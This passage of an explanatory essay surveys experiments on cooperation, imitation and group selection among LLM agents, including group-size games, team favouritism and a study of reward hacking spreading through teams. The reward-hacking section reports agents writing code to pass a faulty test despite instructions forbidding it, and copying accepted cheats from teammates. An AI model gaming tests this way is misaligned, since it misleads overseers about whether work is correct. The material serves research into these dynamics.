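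The market that charged for text gives some support to Hendrycks. Nobody wanted wrong answers, and the agents didn't know how the market paid them, so they couldn't have decided to give worse answers to earn more. Prompts that led to short answers survived, and short answers contained more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single original prompt. Customers who choose AIs only for speed or low prices might unintentionally eliminate careful ones in the same way.

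Later experiments with two-player games found more cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, the prompts of 50 GPT-4o agents evolved for 100 generations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended on which agents were connected and whether the prompts were in English, French or Hindi. GPT-4o did badly in Vallinder and Hughes's game, where partners never met again, so repeated meetings may explain the difference. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had newer models write strategies for a similar game and found a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

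### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* examined large groups, where it is harder for an agent to respond directly to a cheat than in a two-player game. It simulated 512 people whose AI assistants ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each person told the assistant to act either selfishly or for the collective good, and the model turned this instruction into a program that played games of 20 rounds. People then compared their earnings with those of someone chosen at random, and were more likely to copy that person's model and instruction if they had earned less than that person.

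In the first game, players could contribute to a common project. In the second, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvested a resource that could run out. The table shows the results after about 2,000 generations. A welfare score of 0% means the group earned the lowest possible total, and 100% means it earned the highest.

| Game | Group size | People giving collective instructions | Welfare |
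|---|---|---|---|
| Common project | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Common project | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Shared disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

The researchers think group selection helped in the small groups. Groups formed at random, so a group of four sometimes consisted entirely of collective assistants, who then earned a lot and were imitated by others. This almost never happens in a group of 64. In terms of the earlier threshold, F_ST is 1/4 in random groups of four and 1/64 in random groups of 64.

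Chance differences can't be the whole explanation. In the common project, a player gave up 1 unit to add 2 units for the group, so *b* × F_ST was only 0.5 in groups of four, half of what cooperation requires. Reciprocity probably made up some of the shortfall. The typical collective programs from Claude and GPT contributed as long as at least one of the other three players had contributed in the previous round, which gave the others a reason to keep contributing.

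Collective instructions survived in small groups, but selection favoured them in only one of the three games. The simulation occasionally switched people's instructions at random, so about half the population would have given collective instructions without any selection. The share exceeded half only in the shared-resource game. In the other two games, selection favoured selfish instructions even in groups of four.

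The models also interpreted "selfish" differently. Groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish programs still did well in the common project, while GPT's did almost as badly as possible. Such an instruction is much easier to change than a value acquired in training. The experiment shows which requests people may learn to make of obedient assistants, but it can't show whether customers would abandon an assistant that refused to exploit strangers, because it didn't include one.

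Results for one group size may not carry over to another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction between models can magnify their biases, create new ones or reverse their individual preferences, and that these effects do not change in a simple way as groups grow.

### When the lowest contributor wins

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game about a shared disaster. Six players had 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contributed less than 120 in total, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had kept. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed its fair share, 2 units in every round. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last.

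Suppose five Gemini agents play with one Qwen agent in this way, and the risk of catastrophe is 90%. The group contributes 118 units and just misses its target. Each Gemini agent keeps 20 units and can expect to end up with 2, while the Qwen agent keeps 22 and can expect 2.2. By holding back 2 units, the Qwen agent loses most of its expected earnings but still ends up ahead of the others. In the actual games between five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent, the group reached its target 11 times out of 30.

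If these six agents are the whole population, imitation of high earners favours Qwen. If the population is instead 29 Gemini agents and one Qwen agent, randomly assigned to groups of six, most Gemini agents would be in groups without Qwen and keep their 20 units. Gemini agents would then average about 16.9 units, compared with Qwen's 2.2, so imitation would favour Gemini.

Huynh and colleagues used results from mixed games to calculate which of the five models would spread. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to the others in its groups. At 90% risk, the groups this selection produced would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini when the risk was 50% or 90%, but still favoured Qwen when it was 10%. The favoured model could change when selection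 was weak or when the researchers left out a model.

The calculation illustrates how comparing agents across groups can favour cooperation, but it doesn't show that Gemini cared about its group. Four of the five models, including Gemini, contributed roughly their usual amount even when there was no risk of catastrophe and contributing helped nobody. When the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Gemini's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20 units to 1.4. The models may have been splitting things equally out of habit. They also had nothing real to lose, unlike a company that goes bankrupt or a herder whose cattle are stolen.

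In these calculations, agents still imitate other individual agents. Huynh and colleagues cite a more direct test by Luis Celiktemel and others. Prompts became uncooperative when selection acted on individual agents but remained prosocial when it acted on groups. This test is the closest parallel to Darwin's argument, but the selected traits were again prompts, which anyone can rewrite.

### How cheating spreads through a team

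An agent's behaviour can also change without any selection, because of what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. They received programming problems in which one of the tests for checking their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone.

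Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to the statement in the team instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Once a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

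Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents who saw a teammate's cheat nearly always saw it marked as rejected, yet 34% of them went on to cheat. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced the share of agents who copied it only from 96% to 68%.

One reason may be that other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Rejection was also a weak sanction because correct code failed the faulty test. The shared record therefore marked honest work as rejected too, and an agent caught cheating was no worse off than an honest one. A fine, by contrast, falls only on the person who breaks the rule.

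Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning their teammates. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody gave a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Warnings worked much less well when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

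These results weaken the argument that a coalition of identical copies would have no free riders. The agents in each network ran on the same model and had instructions that forbade cheating, but they behaved differently because they had read different things. Members of a coalition can therefore start breaking its rules even if no selfish newcomer joins and their training doesn't change.

When Vaid gave agents a second problem within the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty. But when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing agents regularly might therefore stop some bad habits from spreading.

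In all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test rather than copying the cheat. This suggests that training can give a model standards that hold under pressure from its group. Such standards are closer to the idea of a value-aligned AI than a prompt telling a model to be generous. However, Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

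Agents may also do better if they can agree on rules instead of only copying successful teammates. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents who fished from the same lake and could give up some of their own earnings to punish one another. Each run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed. Groups lasted an average of 16 rounds if they could neither see how well others were doing nor vote on a shared rule, 18 if they could only learn from high earners, and 27 if they could only vote.

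When the agents started with selfish instructions, voting alone worked even better, and groups lasted an average of 38 rounds. In such groups the highest earners are often the ones who overfish, so learning from them can do harm. The result agrees with Singh and colleagues' view that people can design useful rules without competition from other groups. But groups of GPT-4o agents lasted only about 17 rounds with voting alone, so voting does not help much if the voters choose a poor rule.

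### Loyalty to a team

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) adapted a theory that Efferson and colleagues had tested in Papua New Guinea. According to that theory, repeated meetings and rivalry between groups support cooperation much better together than separately. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either as individuals or in two teams of three. The table shows how often they cooperated.

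| Model | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most when the researchers combined the two conditions, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. The third model, Cogito, did not, and it also understood the game least well.

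The experiment is weak evidence for the theory, because its design explains much of the result. With team rivalry only, agents played only against the other team, so they could not cooperate with teammates. In the combined version they could, and they were instructed to seek the highest team score as well as the highest personal one. Two teammates who cooperate earn 6 points together, compared with 5 if one cheats and 2 if both do, so an agent that cooperates with its teammates may just be following instructions. There was also no selection between teams, since no team grew, disappeared or copied the other.

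Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether loyalty to a team leads to unfairness toward outsiders. Eight agents were split into two teams with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a teammate and a member of the other team. In a later test, each agent divided 10 points among itself, a teammate and an outsider. Team names alone led most models to give the teammate about 2 points more than the outsider. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models in the study, the shared history from the ten rounds added between 3.5 and 8 points to this difference. Agents also favoured strangers who had the same team name.

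Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When agents read that everyone had divided points equally, their favouritism nearly disappeared. When they read that their own team had been more generous to the other team, they favoured outsiders too. This happened with all 15 models. These agents therefore copy whatever treatment of outsiders they have observed, and belonging to a team does not inevitably make them hostile to outsiders.

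Some of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided points almost equally when they played with copies of themselves. But after reading an invented history of favouritism, Astra and Sonnet gave teammates almost 6 points more than outsiders. Opus gave them only 0.8 more, although it readily copied generosity toward the other team. A coalition of agents like Astra might treat outsiders fairly until its members saw a series of examples of favouritism, and then quickly start to favour each other.

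Chen's results are also evidence on whether successful groups attract members. When agents could move to a richer team for free, none did on 8 of the 15 models, and at most 10% did on 6 others. Most said they stayed because their teammates had been good to them. Agents were much more likely to leave after bad treatment. When two teammates had mistreated them and the others had gone along with it, at least 92% of agents on 14 of the models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave.

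The agents also responded to enforcement. With almost every model, a public reprimand from the rest of the team restored more of a victim's attachment than an apology or the return of the lost points did. But the favouritism of weaker models depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. With GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of shared history.

### Keeping some distance between groups

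In most of these experiments, a group's rules could not spread to other groups. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* is an exception, although its groups consist of simulated people who use AI. They learn a skill from the best performer in their group. Letting AI do most of the work improves the average person's results but makes everyone's results more alike. Using AI mainly for advice improves the average less but leaves more variation, so someone occasionally surpasses the group's best performer and the others can learn from them. After 18 generations in one comparison, people who used AI for advice overtook those who let it do most of the work.

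People in the model also copy the AI habits of those who are more skilled. Letting AI do the work gives better results at first, so that habit takes over unless people mostly copy members of their own group. In a population of three such groups, one that uses AI for advice has time to pull ahead before the other habit reaches it, and the other groups can later copy its habit because of its success. This happened in one simulation in which 85% of encounters were within groups. In a broader set of runs, it happened only when that share was above about 90%.

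The boundary between groups therefore has to be strong but allow some contact, because otherwise a habit can't spread from one group to another. The researchers recommend keeping organisations separate and training a variety of specialised models.

These conclusions depend on assumptions about how AI affects learning that nobody has tested over many generations. The model also treats AI's effect on learning as constant while the simulated people learn from one another, but developers may release many new AI systems within one human generation.
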